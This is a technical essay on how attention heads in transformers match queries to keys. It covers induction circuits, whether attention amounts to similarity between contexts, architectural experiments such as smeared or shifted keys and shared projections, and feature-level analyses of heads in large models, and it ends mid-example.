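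In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained diffusion models and ordinary left-to-right models with the same architecture on the same web text. The models had only attention layers, between one and three of them, with 16 heads per layer. To test induction, they wrote sequences of 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 tokens. They blanked out tokens in one copy and measured how much the other copy raised the log-probability of the correct tokens, compared with a sequence that did not repeat.

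One-layer models gained almost nothing. Two-layer diffusion models gained 4.13 nats when the intact copy came first, making the probability about 60 times higher, and 4.07 nats when it came second. When the neighbours within four tokens were visible only on the left, they gained 2.23 nats, less than the left-to-right models' 3.46. With both sides visible, the gain rose to 4.39 nats. The diffusion models were therefore no better at using context from one side, but they could combine context from both.

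The circuit has two pathways. In the first layer, one head copies the previous token into each position and another copies the next token. Heads in the second layer then attend from the blank to the intact copy of the missing token, some by matching the left neighbour and others by matching the right. Removing either of the two main first-layer heads in a two-layer model raised the loss by about 2 nats.

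To find out what the second-layer heads match on, Catruna and Radoi analysed six diffusion models, three with two layers and three with three. They replaced a normalisation step in each model with a fixed rescaling and briefly retrained it, so that each attention score was exactly a sum of terms, each pairing one component of the query with one component of the key. In the 25 induction heads they selected, the term in which the same first-layer head supplied both components contributed between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score on the right answer. Every other term contributed less than 2.4.

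For the heads that match left neighbours, the relevant term is (M t_{i−1})^T W M t_{j−1}, the last of the four in the expansion of an induction head's score. In left-to-right models the second term dominates, because the current token is visible and can supply the query by itself. The diffusion models use Q-composition and K-composition together, so the same head writes the feature "the previous token was A" for both the query and the key.

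A large term would not prove that the head uses it to select tokens, since raising all scores equally doesn't change the softmax output. The researchers' conflict prompts provide further evidence. Each prompt had a blank between X and Y and contained the sequences X A Q and J B Y elsewhere, so the context on the left supported A and the context on the right supported B. The six models gave the two answers similar probabilities, with A at most about 1.4 times as likely as B. When both contexts supported A, it was between 8 and 16 times as likely as B. Removing the head that copies the previous token shifted the answer towards B, and removing the head that copies the next token shifted it towards A.

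These heads are the best evidence for the defence because they literally match a feature with itself, but they are still not pure similarity kernels. If all self-scores were equal, such a kernel would score the blank at least as high as the answer, so the answer could get at most half of the attention. In some heads the answer got as much as 0.70, so either self-scores differ or another term lowers the blank's score with itself.

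The evidence also comes only from random tokens and small models that lack the other layers of a normal transformer. Catruna and Radoi do not claim that the same circuit underlies in-context learning in natural language. For left-to-right models, the result shows only that the defender's description would be literally true if the slot were available to the head.

### One circuit, two matrices

Splitting the residual stream into two parts shows why neither side can settle the dispute by pointing to a matrix. As in the six-entry version of the "A B C A" circuit, let x_j = (t_j, t_{j−1}), with the position's own token in the first part and its previous token in the second. For any vocabulary and a match strength of 1, the induction head's query-key matrix is

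W = [[0, I], [0, 0]],

where I is the identity.

Nichani and colleagues found this block matrix in trained models. Their models append each layer's output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so the parts stay separate. In an example with 10 possible tokens and texts of 20 tokens, the second-layer matrix was 60×60. After training, all its entries were small except in a 10×10 block that compared the current token with the token the first layer had copied. That block converged to the identity.

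Nichani and colleagues generated texts in which each token could depend on some earlier one, not necessarily the previous one, and the first layer learned to attend to that earlier token and copy it. The second layer still compared tokens for sameness. Their proof starts the block that makes this comparison at a small multiple of the identity and fixes the other blocks at zero, so it can't explain why training would lead to the identity. Their experiment is better evidence on that point because it did not fix the other blocks.

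A critic can cite W, whose symmetric part has eigenvalues of both signs, here ½ and −½. For example, if one position holds A after B and another holds B after A, each scores 0 with itself and 1 with the other, which cannot happen with an ordinary similarity kernel.

A defender can cite the path from token to token. The previous-token head's output matrix is M = [[0, 0], [I, 0]], and the product is

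W M = [[I, 0], [0, 0]].

On tokens this is the identity, an ordinary similarity kernel.

The diffusion circuit has yet another block matrix. In an idealised form, the three kinds of head compare as follows:

| Head | Query-key matrix | Score | Eigenvalues of the symmetric part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches identical tokens | [[I, 0], [0, 0]] | t_i^T t_j | 1 and 0 |
| Induction, left to right | [[0, I], [0, 0]] | t_i^T t_{j−1} | ½ and −½ |
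| Induction in a blank, left neighbour | [[0, 0], [0, I]] | t_{i−1}^T t_{j−1} | 1 and 0 |

Both calculations for the left-to-right head are correct. W compares the vectors at positions i and j, while the path term compares the tokens at positions i and j − 1. The critic is right about the usual explanation of attention, that a token attends to tokens that resemble it, because that is a claim about i and j. The defender's statement is true, but it is about i and j − 1, and the defender needs the idea of a shared context to turn it into a statement about the attended position.

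### Does a shared context form groups?

According to the usual explanation, attention also sorts tokens into groups. In a left-to-right model, the relation behind an induction head is "j follows a copy of i's token". This relation isn't symmetric. In the text "A B C A B D A E", ignoring the causal mask, the third A has the relation to the first B, but not the reverse, because the third A follows D. The relation isn't transitive either. The first B has it to C, but the third A does not, because C follows B.

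The defender's relation, "i and j have the same left neighbour", does better because it is symmetric and transitive, and also reflexive if the start of the text counts as a left neighbour. It divides the example into the tokens that follow A (B, B and E), those that follow B (C and D), and three groups with a single A each. Such groups put unlike tokens together and separate copies of the same token. They are less arbitrary in natural text, where most words that follow "Aunt" are names, for example, but having the same left neighbour is still different from sharing a concept.

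A more serious problem for the defence is that a left-to-right induction head doesn't attend within these groups. The third A attends to the two earlier Bs, although its left neighbour is D and theirs is A. Those Bs are in the group that the next token will join, but that token has no vector yet. The head adds information about B to the vector at A instead, so the members of a group don't move towards one another as they would in mean-shift clustering.

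A blank in a diffusion model does have a vector, so a head that matches left neighbours attends within the blank's own group. But the two pathways together no longer form groups, because their matches are not transitive. In the conflict prompts, the blank shares a left neighbour with A and a right neighbour with B, and the model treats both as good matches for the blank, even though A and B share neither neighbour with each other. Grouping by context therefore works for a single exact neighbour but fails once the model combines different parts of the context.

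### The objection that any head would qualify

Every query-key matrix factors into two projections, so we can describe any high score as a match between query and key. Unless the reply that induction is similarity between contexts excludes some possible heads, it is no different from the formal inner-product reading.

The reply's notion of similarity should exclude a head that follows a substitution code. Suppose the code replaces A with B, B with C and C with A, and the head attends from each token to whatever followed the coded one. At the end of "A B C A", it attends to C, because C follows B. Its query-key matrix is [[0, P], [0, 0]], where P carries out the substitution. If W_Q applies the code to the current token, the query at the last A and the key at C are identical, so the match is as exact as an induction head's.

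The symmetric part of its W has the same eigenvalues, ½ and −½, so these eigenvalues alone cannot distinguish the two heads. The path from token to token does distinguish them, because it is the identity for an induction head and P for this head, and P gives every token a score of 0 with its own copy.

The defence should therefore require both sides to share a feature that one could name without reading the code from the weights. The slot after A and a token after A both have A on the left, but the slot after A and a token after B share no such feature. This condition makes the defence testable, and the trained models of Nichani and colleagues pass the test, since their block converged to the identity rather than to some other table of pairs.

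Passing the test doesn't require any resemblance between the vectors that represent the feature. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, analyse a simplified two-layer model with random token vectors, in which a fixed random matrix M turns the vector for A into the one for "the previous token was A". In a high-dimensional space, the two vectors are nearly perpendicular. The model can still pair them with a matrix such as

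W = sum over tokens a of e_a (M e_a)^T,

where e_a is the vector for token a. Bietti and colleagues call this an associative memory. It stores a list of pairs, and the same kind of matrix could just as well pair each token with the coded version of another.

They also trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on texts in which each trigger character was always followed by the same output character within a text. The output characters changed from text to text, so the model had to find them by induction. When the triggers were the same in every text, the two-layer model predicted the outputs with over 99% accuracy after their first occurrence, compared with about 55% for a one-layer model. But its induction head responded only to those triggers and not to other repeated characters. When the triggers varied between texts, accuracy was 95% and the head responded to every repeated character.

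The head trained on fixed triggers had learned which characters to match, but not how to compare tokens for sameness in general. Bietti and colleagues take this as a sign of memory in the attention layer. The defence is true of such a head for the triggers but false for the rest of the vocabulary, even though the head has the same architecture as the one that matches everything. An induction head learns to match like with like because, in its training text, a repeated token is often followed by what followed it before.

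## Experiments that change what queries and keys can express

In an ordinary transformer, each query and each key is computed from the residual stream at a single position, and queries and keys have separate projections. Researchers have trained models that change one of these two features. If, as the similarity reading holds, a head compares the two tokens themselves, adding part of the preceding token's key to every key should only blur the comparison. If the head measures similarity in the ordinary sense, queries and keys should be able to share one projection with little loss in performance.

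### Mixing each key with the one before it

In the K-composition circuit, an earlier layer supplies keys that describe the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues tested what happens when the architecture supplies them instead. In their "smeared key" models, each head replaces its keys by

k_j ← s k_j + (1 − s) k_{j−1},

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns in training.

Take the text "A B C A" again, with a head that scores 5 for identical tokens and 0 for different ones. If s is 1, the last A divides its attention between the two As, as before. If s is 0, each key describes only the preceding token, and B gets 98% of the weight. B still gets 95% when s is 0.1, but only 32% when s is 0.5, because a match with the attended token then counts as much as a match with its predecessor. A single layer can therefore perform induction if the head learns a small s.

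The query-key matrix W in this example is 5 times the identity, an ordinary similarity kernel. A standard two-layer model needs an off-diagonal block matrix for the same behaviour. In the smeared design, the architecture does the shifting, so W only has to compare tokens for sameness. This fits the view that attention measures similarity between contexts, but the design also allows any other W, so it doesn't force heads to match similar tokens.

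Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In ordinary models with two or more layers, this difference grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 during the short phase of training when induction heads form. In ordinary one-layer models, it stayed small. With smeared keys, the difference also grew in one-layer models, and it grew earlier than usual in deeper ones.

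The one-layer result also weakens an alternative explanation that Olsson and colleagues raised. They suggested that the abrupt change in deeper models might happen when layers learn to use each other's outputs in general, induction heads being only one of several results. A one-layer model has no second attention layer that could learn this, yet it improved once its keys could include information about the preceding token.

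Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large gain in in-context learning. They add that larger models may have other mechanisms and the mechanism may change during training. They rate the experiment as medium-strength evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones, which seems about right. Their measure is an average over text, so it shows that the shift is useful but not which tokens the heads then matched.

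The keys in GPT-2's position-based induction circuit only have to carry the attended token's own position, so not every induction head needs a key that describes another token.

### Shifting the query, the key or both

*KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) takes up the same question, whether a slight change to attention would let a single layer perform induction. Maitra (2026), in *Momentum Attention*, proposed another such change, which subtracts the preceding vector instead of adding it:

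k_j ← (1 + γ) k_j − γ k_{j−1}.

Queries change in the same way, and γ sets the strength of the shift. Maitra derives the formula from Hamiltonian mechanics, but the arithmetic is a weighted difference between neighbouring vectors. In a one-layer model trained to recall which items were paired, accuracy was 83.4% with the shift and 1.2% (chance level) without it.

Maitra's proof that one layer can perform induction does not explain this result. The proof relies on the product of the preceding tokens' query and key, which is large when the current and attended tokens both follow the same word. If the current and attended tokens also match each other, the attended token is the earlier copy of A, but an induction head has to attend to the B after that copy.

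Induction depends on the product of the current query with the preceding key, which enters the score with a minus sign. A head can therefore perform induction by giving identical tokens a negative product. Suppose W is −c times the identity, with c positive, and only the keys shift. In "A B C A", the last A then gives B a score of γc, C a score of 0 and each A a score of −(1 + γ)c. The head performs induction although its W is the negative of a similarity kernel, whereas the smeared design needed a positive one for the same behaviour. One can therefore infer little about what a head attends to from the sign of W without knowing how the architecture forms its keys.

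Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Space Attention*, tested shifting the queries and shifting the keys, separately and together. They call the subtracted vector the "ghost key". In small one-layer models, shifting only the keys gave 94.9% accuracy, shifting both queries and keys gave 81.1%, and shifting only the queries gave below-chance accuracy.

An earlier example shows why shifting the query fails. The texts "A B D C A" and "D B A C A" should continue with B and C respectively, but both end in "C A". A query that combines the last two tokens is the same in both texts, and so are the unshifted keys of B and C if position plays no part. The head therefore cannot prefer B in one text and C in the other. In a single layer, the key has to contain the information about the neighbouring token.

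Shifting both queries and keys probably did worse than shifting only the keys because it adds the product of the preceding query with the current key. With the same W as before, this product raises the score on copies of the token just before the current one. In "A B C A", C then ties with B.

Maitra and colleagues say that shifting only the keys is the better design for accuracy at one-layer induction. On a version of the task with random offsets, however, the unshifted model did best at every depth they tested and reached 99% within 500 training steps. In twelve-layer models with 91 million parameters, a shift of 0.8 produced induction in all three runs, after 717 steps on average, compared with two of three runs and 2,700 steps without it. At the same learning rate, induction did not emerge with shifts above about 0.9. The comparison of the three shifts is useful because it isolates the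 key, but there is little evidence that such shifts help more generally.

### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

With a built-in shift, the model has one less thing to learn in training. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied this learning process by clamping chosen activations throughout training, which kept them under experimental control while the rest of the model learned.

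They identified three subcircuits whose interaction drives the formation of induction heads and causes the abrupt drop in loss. The subcircuits also helped explain how the timing of that drop depends on the training data. This fits the fact that smeared-key models improve earlier, since they don't have to learn a previous-token head but still have to learn the match and the copying. The time at which induction appears is therefore poor evidence about the match alone, because a delay in any one part can hold up the others.

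Clamping tests what a circuit needs in order to form. It provides less evidence about which features a trained head compares, because a subcircuit could be necessary for learning under many different query-key matrices.

### One projection for queries and keys

Kayyam, Madan Gopal and Lewis (2026), in *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, trained models in which queries, keys and values share projections. They mainly wanted to save memory, but sharing a projection between queries and keys also tests the similarity reading, because it makes W equal to P^T P and so forces every head to be an ordinary similarity kernel on the residual stream.

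The language models had 300 million parameters and were trained on about 10 billion tokens. The table gives their perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) and the accuracy of much smaller models on four other tasks (higher is better). In "reverse" the model reverses a list of digits, and in "swap" it exchanges the list's two halves. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small images to classify.

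| Shared projection | Perplexity | Reverse | Swap | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.11 | 52.9% | 52.4% | 70.0% | 43.0% |
| Key and value | 5.27 | 51.0% | 51.1% | 69.4% | 42.8% |
| Query and key | 5.36 | 47.5% | 47.1% | 71.5% | 44.7% |
| All three | 6.41 | 29.5% | 30.7% | 71.5% | 42.3% |

Sharing one projection between queries and keys raised perplexity by 4.9%, while sharing one between keys and values raised it by 3.1%. Both changes remove the same number of parameters, about 7% of the model, so the smaller size may account for part of each increase but not for the difference between them, which is only 1.7%. On the training text, the model with shared queries and keys was almost level with the standard one, at 5.66 against 5.64.

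Kayyam and colleagues also trained models with 1.2 billion parameters, where sharing keys and values raised perplexity by 2.5%. They did not train a model this large with shared queries and keys, so the finding about queries and keys in language comes from a single model size.

The loss is still larger than Tsai and colleagues found on Wikipedia text, where their models did not have to use the shared projection to express order.

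Kayyam and colleagues attribute the loss to the symmetric scores of a shared projection, which they argue break the directionality that language modelling requires. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they note that the causal mask already makes attention in language models one-sided, and they give this as the reason for not adding a positional correction to those models.

Their results on lists suggest a different cause. Reversing a list of four digits requires positions 1 and 4 to attend to each other, and likewise positions 2 and 3. This relation is symmetric, as is the one needed to swap the list's two halves, so symmetric scores can express both tasks. But if all self-scores are equal, a shared projection can't give another position a higher score than the token itself.

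Kayyam and colleagues' attention maps fit this second account. On the reversal task, standard models attended from each position to its mirror image, so their maps showed one diagonal line. The maps of models with shared queries and keys showed an X, because each position also attended to itself. Adding a positional term to each pair's score raised accuracy on the swap task from 47.1% to 53.0%. In a model with all three projections shared, the same term restored the single line on the reversal task. That line is symmetric, so the term must at least have stopped positions from attending to themselves.

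A similar pull may explain the loss in language. Kayyam and colleagues observed that tokens in such models attend strongly to themselves, and that rescaling those self-scores brought no consistent improvement. A more decisive test would use a W of the form P^T S P, where S is diagonal with entries of 1 and −1, like the probe that Li and colleagues used for image patches. This W is symmetric but can give a token a negative score with itself. If a model with this W performed as well as the standard one, the problem would be self-similarity and not symmetry.

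The loss may be small for two reasons. A head with a shared projection can still find the token after an earlier copy, and although it gives that token at most half its attention if all tokens have equal self-scores, half is often enough because later layers can amplify what the head copied. The model can also lengthen the vectors of tokens that others should attend to, which raises their self-scores. Perplexity, an average over all tokens, does not show which of these solutions the models learned or whether they formed induction heads.

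Sharing all three projections did far more damage to the language model. An induction head has to match the token before the attended one and copy the attended token itself. When only the key and value are the same, one vector can hold the identities of both tokens, and a separate query can select for the preceding token while W_O reads out the attended one. When the query is the same too, it also contains the identities of both its own token and the one before it, so unwanted matches add to the score.

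In image classification, by contrast, shared queries and keys did not reduce accuracy, and the small gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 may be noise. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger dataset, the model with one projection for everything scored 38.1% and the standard model 33.1%, from one run each. When the task was to find the odd one out among ten images, the scores were 80.0% with shared queries and keys and 78.9% without. Attention by similarity thus seems sufficient for these tasks. However, all the models were small or briefly trained, and the results do not show that standard vision models have heads that attend by similarity.

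Kayyam and colleagues also examined trained standard models. The query and key matrices had an average cosine similarity of 0.42, and the key and value matrices 0.73. Multiplying W_Q and W_K entry by entry and adding up the products gives the trace of W, summed over heads, so a positive similarity between them means that a random vector tends to get a positive score with itself. Standard heads lean towards self-similarity on average, but they are not constrained to.

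### Symmetry and directionality in trained weights

A modified model may not resemble a standard one, so some researchers instead analyze the weights of standard models. In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati and colleagues compared two kinds of transformer this way. Decoder-only models such as GPT, Llama 3 and Mistral predict each token from the earlier ones. Encoder-only models such as BERT fill in missing tokens using the text on both sides.

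Their symmetry score compares the symmetric part of the query-key matrix, W_s, with its antisymmetric part, W_a:

symmetry = (‖W_s‖² − ‖W_a‖²) / ‖W‖².

This is the measure mentioned earlier, which runs from 1 to −1. (The published formula has an extra factor of 2, which would double that range.)

Their directionality score concerns rows and columns with unusually large norms. Row a of W describes how entry a of the attending position's vector affects the score, and column b does the same for entry b of the attended position's vector. Let r be the sum of all row norms that exceed the average by a set number of standard deviations, and c the corresponding sum for columns. Then

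directionality = (r − c) / (r + c).

A negative value means that a few columns dominate, so that a few entries of the attended vector have a large influence on scores.

Encoder-only models had more symmetric query-key matrices than decoder-only models, whose matrices were more strongly directional, with large columns. The contrast held across several families of language models and in models for images and audio. Saponati and colleagues then trained 12-layer models of both kinds from scratch. The symmetry and directionality scores both began at zero, and the same difference developed during training. In the decoders' middle layers, the antisymmetric part of the matrices became strong.

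They explain the contrast by the form of the gradient. Each training step changes W by a sum of terms

β_ij x_i x_j^T,

where β_ij depends on how token j contributed to the error in predicting token i. An encoder uses each token to help predict the other, so a pair contributes both β_ij x_i x_j^T and β_ji x_j x_i^T. If the two coefficients are similar, the sum is nearly symmetric. A decoder uses only the earlier token to predict the later one, so one of the two terms is missing. Saponati and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, left-to-right training produces more large columns than large rows on average.

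A further experiment supports the link between symmetry and the encoder's task. Encoders started with symmetric query-key matrices, which training could then change freely. In 4-layer models, the final loss on Wikipedia text was 0.812, compared with 0.984 for the ordinary model, and the symmetric start reached the ordinary model's final loss in 73% less time. The gains were smaller in 12-layer models, with a loss of 0.247 instead of 0.256 on the same text and a slightly higher loss on one of the other two collections. The matrices lost some of their symmetry during training but ended more symmetric than those with a random start.

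These results show that the training task shapes W, but neither score reveals what a head matches. The symmetry score takes these values for idealised heads:

| Head | Symmetry score |
|---|---|
| Attends to copies of the current token | 1 |
| Avoids copies of the current token | 1 |
| Induction in a blank, by the left neighbour | 1 |
| Attends to the previous token, with frequencies 1 and 0.1 | 0.28 |
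| Induction, left to right | 0 |
| Induction through a substitution code | 0 |

A head that matches identical tokens gets the same score as one that avoids them, and an ordinary induction head gets about the same score as a large random matrix. The two versions of induction do differ in the direction Saponati and colleagues found, with the model that sees both sides scoring higher. But a difference between whole families of models could have many other causes. Saponati and colleagues also compute one matrix per layer, which can hide differences between heads.

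The directionality score is largely unrelated to whether a head attends to earlier tokens. In every matrix behind this table, including that of the previous-token head, which attends only to earlier tokens, the rows and columns have the same set of norms, so neither side dominates. The score also depends on the coordinates in which the model stores its vectors.

### What the first steps of training write into the weights

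Finding out what a matrix matches requires expressing it in terms of tokens. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, did this for the beginning of training, when the weights are still small enough to calculate from statistics of the text. They studied attention-only models, in which each token has its own entry in the vector and W is a table of scores for pairs of tokens.

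They build the weights from three maps between tokens:

- The bigram map records how often one token directly follows another, compared with an even spread over the vocabulary. It links "red" to "truck".
- The interchangeability map records how similar two tokens are in what tends to come directly before them. It links "happy" to "sad".
- The context map records how often one token appears anywhere earlier in a text that then contains the other. It links "fish" to "pond".

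If B is the bigram map, the interchangeability map is B^T B, an ordinary similarity kernel. It measures how much two tokens share the same left neighbours across the whole training text. Someone who defends induction as similarity between contexts relies on the same relation, but within the current text.

Im and colleagues prove that, after s small steps from a start at or near zero, the output matrix is close to a multiple of B that grows in proportion to s. The value matrix, which combines the context and bigram maps, grows roughly as s². The query-key matrix grows roughly as s⁴, so attention starts to select tokens only after the model has begun to learn which tokens tend to follow which.

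The query-key matrix combines all three maps. The calculation first scores each earlier token by how well it predicts the next token, using contexts in which that next token or an interchangeable one appeared. It then removes future tokens and centres the scores. Finally, it assigns each score to the token just before the predicted one, because that is where the model makes the prediction, and averages over the training text.

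For example, in "A pond in the garden was filled with colourful fish", the token "pond" helps to predict "fish". The score therefore goes to the pair in which "colourful" attends to "pond", though those two words need not resemble each other. Jiang and colleagues' gradient calculation had also raised the scores of tokens that helped to predict the answer. Tokens that help to predict the next word often share its topic, which may be why attention often looks like grouping by concept.

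Im and colleagues tested the calculation on a small model with three attention layers, trained on simple children's stories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. With a low learning rate, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual weights stayed above 0.998 for all 100 passes through the data. With a learning rate ten times higher, it was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100, by which time the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35.

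They then compared their prediction with Pythia-1.4B, a standard language model with published training checkpoints. Agreement was strong early in training in every layer except the first, then weakened, starting with the earlier layers. This comparison is less direct because they averaged the query-key matrices of all heads in a layer to get a table of token pairs, then compared covariance matrices instead of the tables themselves. Reversing the sign of every score leaves a covariance matrix unchanged, so a layer that avoids the predicted tokens could agree with the prediction as well as one that attends to them.

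The theorem also gives every layer the same leading term, so that term cannot account for a previous-token head in one layer and an induction head in the next. This difference has to develop later, as heads move away from their common starting point. Im and colleagues examined individual heads in three of Pythia's 24 layers and found that those in layer 13 diverged from one another sooner than those in layers 2 and 24.

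## What heads in large language models match on

Researchers have worked out what a query-key matrix matches mainly in small models, often trained on data where one kind of match was useful. In ordinary text, many kinds are useful, because a title helps predict a name, a rhyme helps predict a line break, and an earlier phrase helps predict its own repetition. A third position in the dispute is therefore that an attention score in a large model adds up many matches, some between similar features and some between different ones.

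An attention score can combine similarity with other kinds of match because it is a sum over all pairs of a query feature and a key feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the last token of "Aunt Sally and Bob waved. Aunt" gives "Sally" 3 points for a match of like with like, since "Aunt" is both the current token and the token before "Sally". It gives "Sally" 2 more points for a complementary match, since names often follow "Aunt" and "Sally" is a name. "Bob" also gets those 2 points, so "Sally" outscores "Bob" entirely because of the first match, but outscores "waved" because of both.

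### Expanding a score in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues looked for such pairs in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They got the features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, plus a constant and an error. Each direction gets a label based on the texts in which it is active. The expanded score has terms for the constant and the error as well as for pairs of features.

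Most heads play no part in a given answer, so the researchers also had to find the ones that do. For a feature s at the attended position and a feature t that it helps to activate at the attending position, head h contributes

a_s a_t (v_t^T W_O W_V v_s) · weight_h(i, j),

where a_s and a_t are the strengths of the features and v_s and v_t their directions. They expanded the scores of the heads with the largest contributions.

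On the prompt about Aunt Sally, the heads that carried "Sally" to the second "Aunt" gave high scores to names of any kind, and added to the score of any token with a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues then scaled that feature at "Sally", but only in the keys of a selected 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they removed it from those keys, the model predicted generic names for an aunt instead of "Sally".

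This differs slightly from the induction circuit in two-layer models, where the key records that the previous token was "Aunt". The feature in Haiku is broader, because an uncle's name would activate it too. But it still depends on the context, since the token "Sally" alone doesn't indicate an aunt.

An earlier group of heads supplies that context. They attend from "Sally" to the first "Aunt" and turn a feature for "Aunt" into one for "the last token was Aunt". This is what a previous-token head does, but the largest terms in their attention scores came from content. The query carried a "first name" feature, and the key carried a "title before a name" feature, which is active on words such as "Aunt" and "Mr".

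Matching on content alone would not make these heads reliable. In "Mr Smith met Aunt Sally", both "Mr" and "Aunt" are titles before a name, so this pair of features adds about the same amount to both scores, which cancels in the softmax. Something else, presumably distance, must favour "Aunt". Kamath and colleagues left position out of their analysis and raised the same problem. Their heads may therefore be more like the positional head in Gemma 7B than the list of features suggests.

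The clearest case of several matches in one score comes from a longer name. When the prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends in "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". Two pairs contributed independently: "Mary" in the query with "token after Mary" in the key, and "name of an aunt or uncle" with itself. The crossed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contributed little. The contributions of the four pairs therefore form a table like

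[[p, 0], [0, q]],

with p and q positive. A matrix with a single term u v^T could not produce this table, because any such matrix that scores both matched pairs must also score the crossed ones. At least two separate matches are at work. Kamath and colleagues call even this a dramatic oversimplification, since further pairs also contribute. One of these joins the constant part of the query to features for names, which gives names a higher score whatever the attending token is.

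### Answers, opposites and rhymes

In another prompt, the model had to choose whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865. It answered "B", for 1945. The feature that mattered on the key side was "correct answer", which was active on the tokens of option B. It interacted both with the constant part of the query and with query features that signal that a multiple-choice answer is due. So these heads always tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for one. Suppressing the feature on option B and adding it to another option changed the model's choice. Error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens, so the analysis did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

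Luger and colleagues used ordinary text to examine the head that selects the answer to multiple-choice questions, and found no such questions among the examples with the strongest attention. The head also paired features in sentiment classification and in dialogue between two speakers. In each case the key marked some content as relevant and the query signalled that matching content was about to follow. The features for "relevant" from different tasks were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key projection mapped them close together. What these features share can be described only loosely, and the researchers are not fully convinced that the head has a single function.

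Haiku completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". Here a different kind of pair raised the attention scores, with features for "opposite" in the query and features for adjectives in the key. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features, the model began to predict "petit" and its synonyms. Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but smaller effect.

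They also found heads that respond when two things agree and heads that respond when they clash. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In what they call concordance heads, "yellow" in the query and "banana" in the key raised the attention score, while "red" and "banana" lowered it. In discordance heads, these effects were reversed. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from yes to no. The same heads also appeared to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

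The eigenvalues of W were mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads. In these heads, unlike in induction heads, the relevant comparison is between the two positions themselves, so the signs are a useful guide to whether the head prefers a match.

An induction head can match words that rhyme instead of identical tokens. Luger and colleagues describe a head that attends from "gleam", at the end of a line, to the line break after an earlier "dream". The largest pair matches an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break, just as an ordinary induction head would. In Haiku, induction heads in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers matched more loosely, for example across languages or between "aunt" and "uncle".

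Every pair satisfies the formal inner-product reading, so the last column of the table gives the strongest claim that fits:

| Case | Query | Key | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt Mary Sue | Current token is "Mary" | Token after "Mary" | Feature-level matching |
| Aunt Mary Sue | Name of an aunt or uncle | Name of an aunt or uncle | Feature-level matching |
| Aunt Sally, later heads | Name of an aunt or uncle is due | Name of an aunt or uncle | Feature-level matching |
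| Aunt Sally, earlier heads | First name | Title before a name | Formal only |
| Rhyme | "ea" sound at line end | Line break after "ee" sound | Feature-level matching |
| Multiple choice | Answer is due | Correct answer | Formal only |
| Multiple choice | Constant | Correct answer | Formal only |
| French opposite | Opposite | Adjective | Formal only |
| Banana, concordance | Yellow | Banana | Token-level similarity |
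| Banana, discordance | Red | Banana | Formal only |

Some of these entries are debatable. "Mary" and "Sue" are both first names, so token-level similarity partly fits the second row, although the feature also depends on the preceding "Aunt". The third row assumes, like the reply about contexts, that a query can describe the slot after it. In multiple choice, the key must mark an answer as correct, and the query contains no information about which option that is, so the two differ even if the same assumption is extended to say that both concern an answer.

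The row with a constant query is the least debatable. The query is the same for every attending token, so it can raise the attention a position receives, but not because that position is similar to the attending token.

### What the expansion leaves out

The expansion leaves out the competition between positions in the softmax and, in models with rotary embeddings, the effect of distance on the score.

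Removing a feature from a few heads can also make those heads seem less important than they are, because other heads compensate. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention of all the heads they were not changing, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to produce the same effect on "Aunt Sally". They suspect that when one head stops attending to a position, another head in a later layer starts attending to it.

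A more basic limit is that the heads were chosen for their role on one prompt. Luger and colleagues studied a head known for measuring the length of a line and found that it also joins the parts of split words and years. In 1776, for example, it attends from "776" to "1". The feature pairs for individual years suggest that the head covers every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried all these years in one sentence, it attended strongly only up to 1986. Plausible labels for both features in a pair therefore don't guarantee that we know the rule the head follows.

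The tokens themselves can be even more misleading. The head that avoids a country's own cities attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had written features for Zambia at that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, and with the 51 other African countries the median was 0.27. As in an induction circuit, K-composition lets the key describe something elsewhere in the text, but here a match with the query lowers the score instead of raising it.

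Finally, a single head may be the wrong unit of analysis, because some matches may belong to several heads together. In *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary laboratory notes, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained models to reproduce an attention layer from simple features. Models limited to one head per feature needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy.

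### Finding a shared feature by contrast

The dictionary of features introduces errors of its own, which Lee and colleagues avoid by working directly with queries and keys. They start with a property that might matter, then compare keys that share that property with the query against keys that don't.

For example, suppose every item has a colour c and a size s, each coded as 1 or −1. A head's query is q = (2c, s), where c and s describe the wanted item, and its key is k = (c′, s′). To isolate colour, take for each query one key with the same colour and one with the opposite colour, and give both keys the same random size. Then average the matrix q k^T over many examples of each kind:

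same colour: [[2, 0], [0, 0]]
opposite colour: [[−2, 0], [0, 0]]
difference: [[4, 0], [0, 0]].

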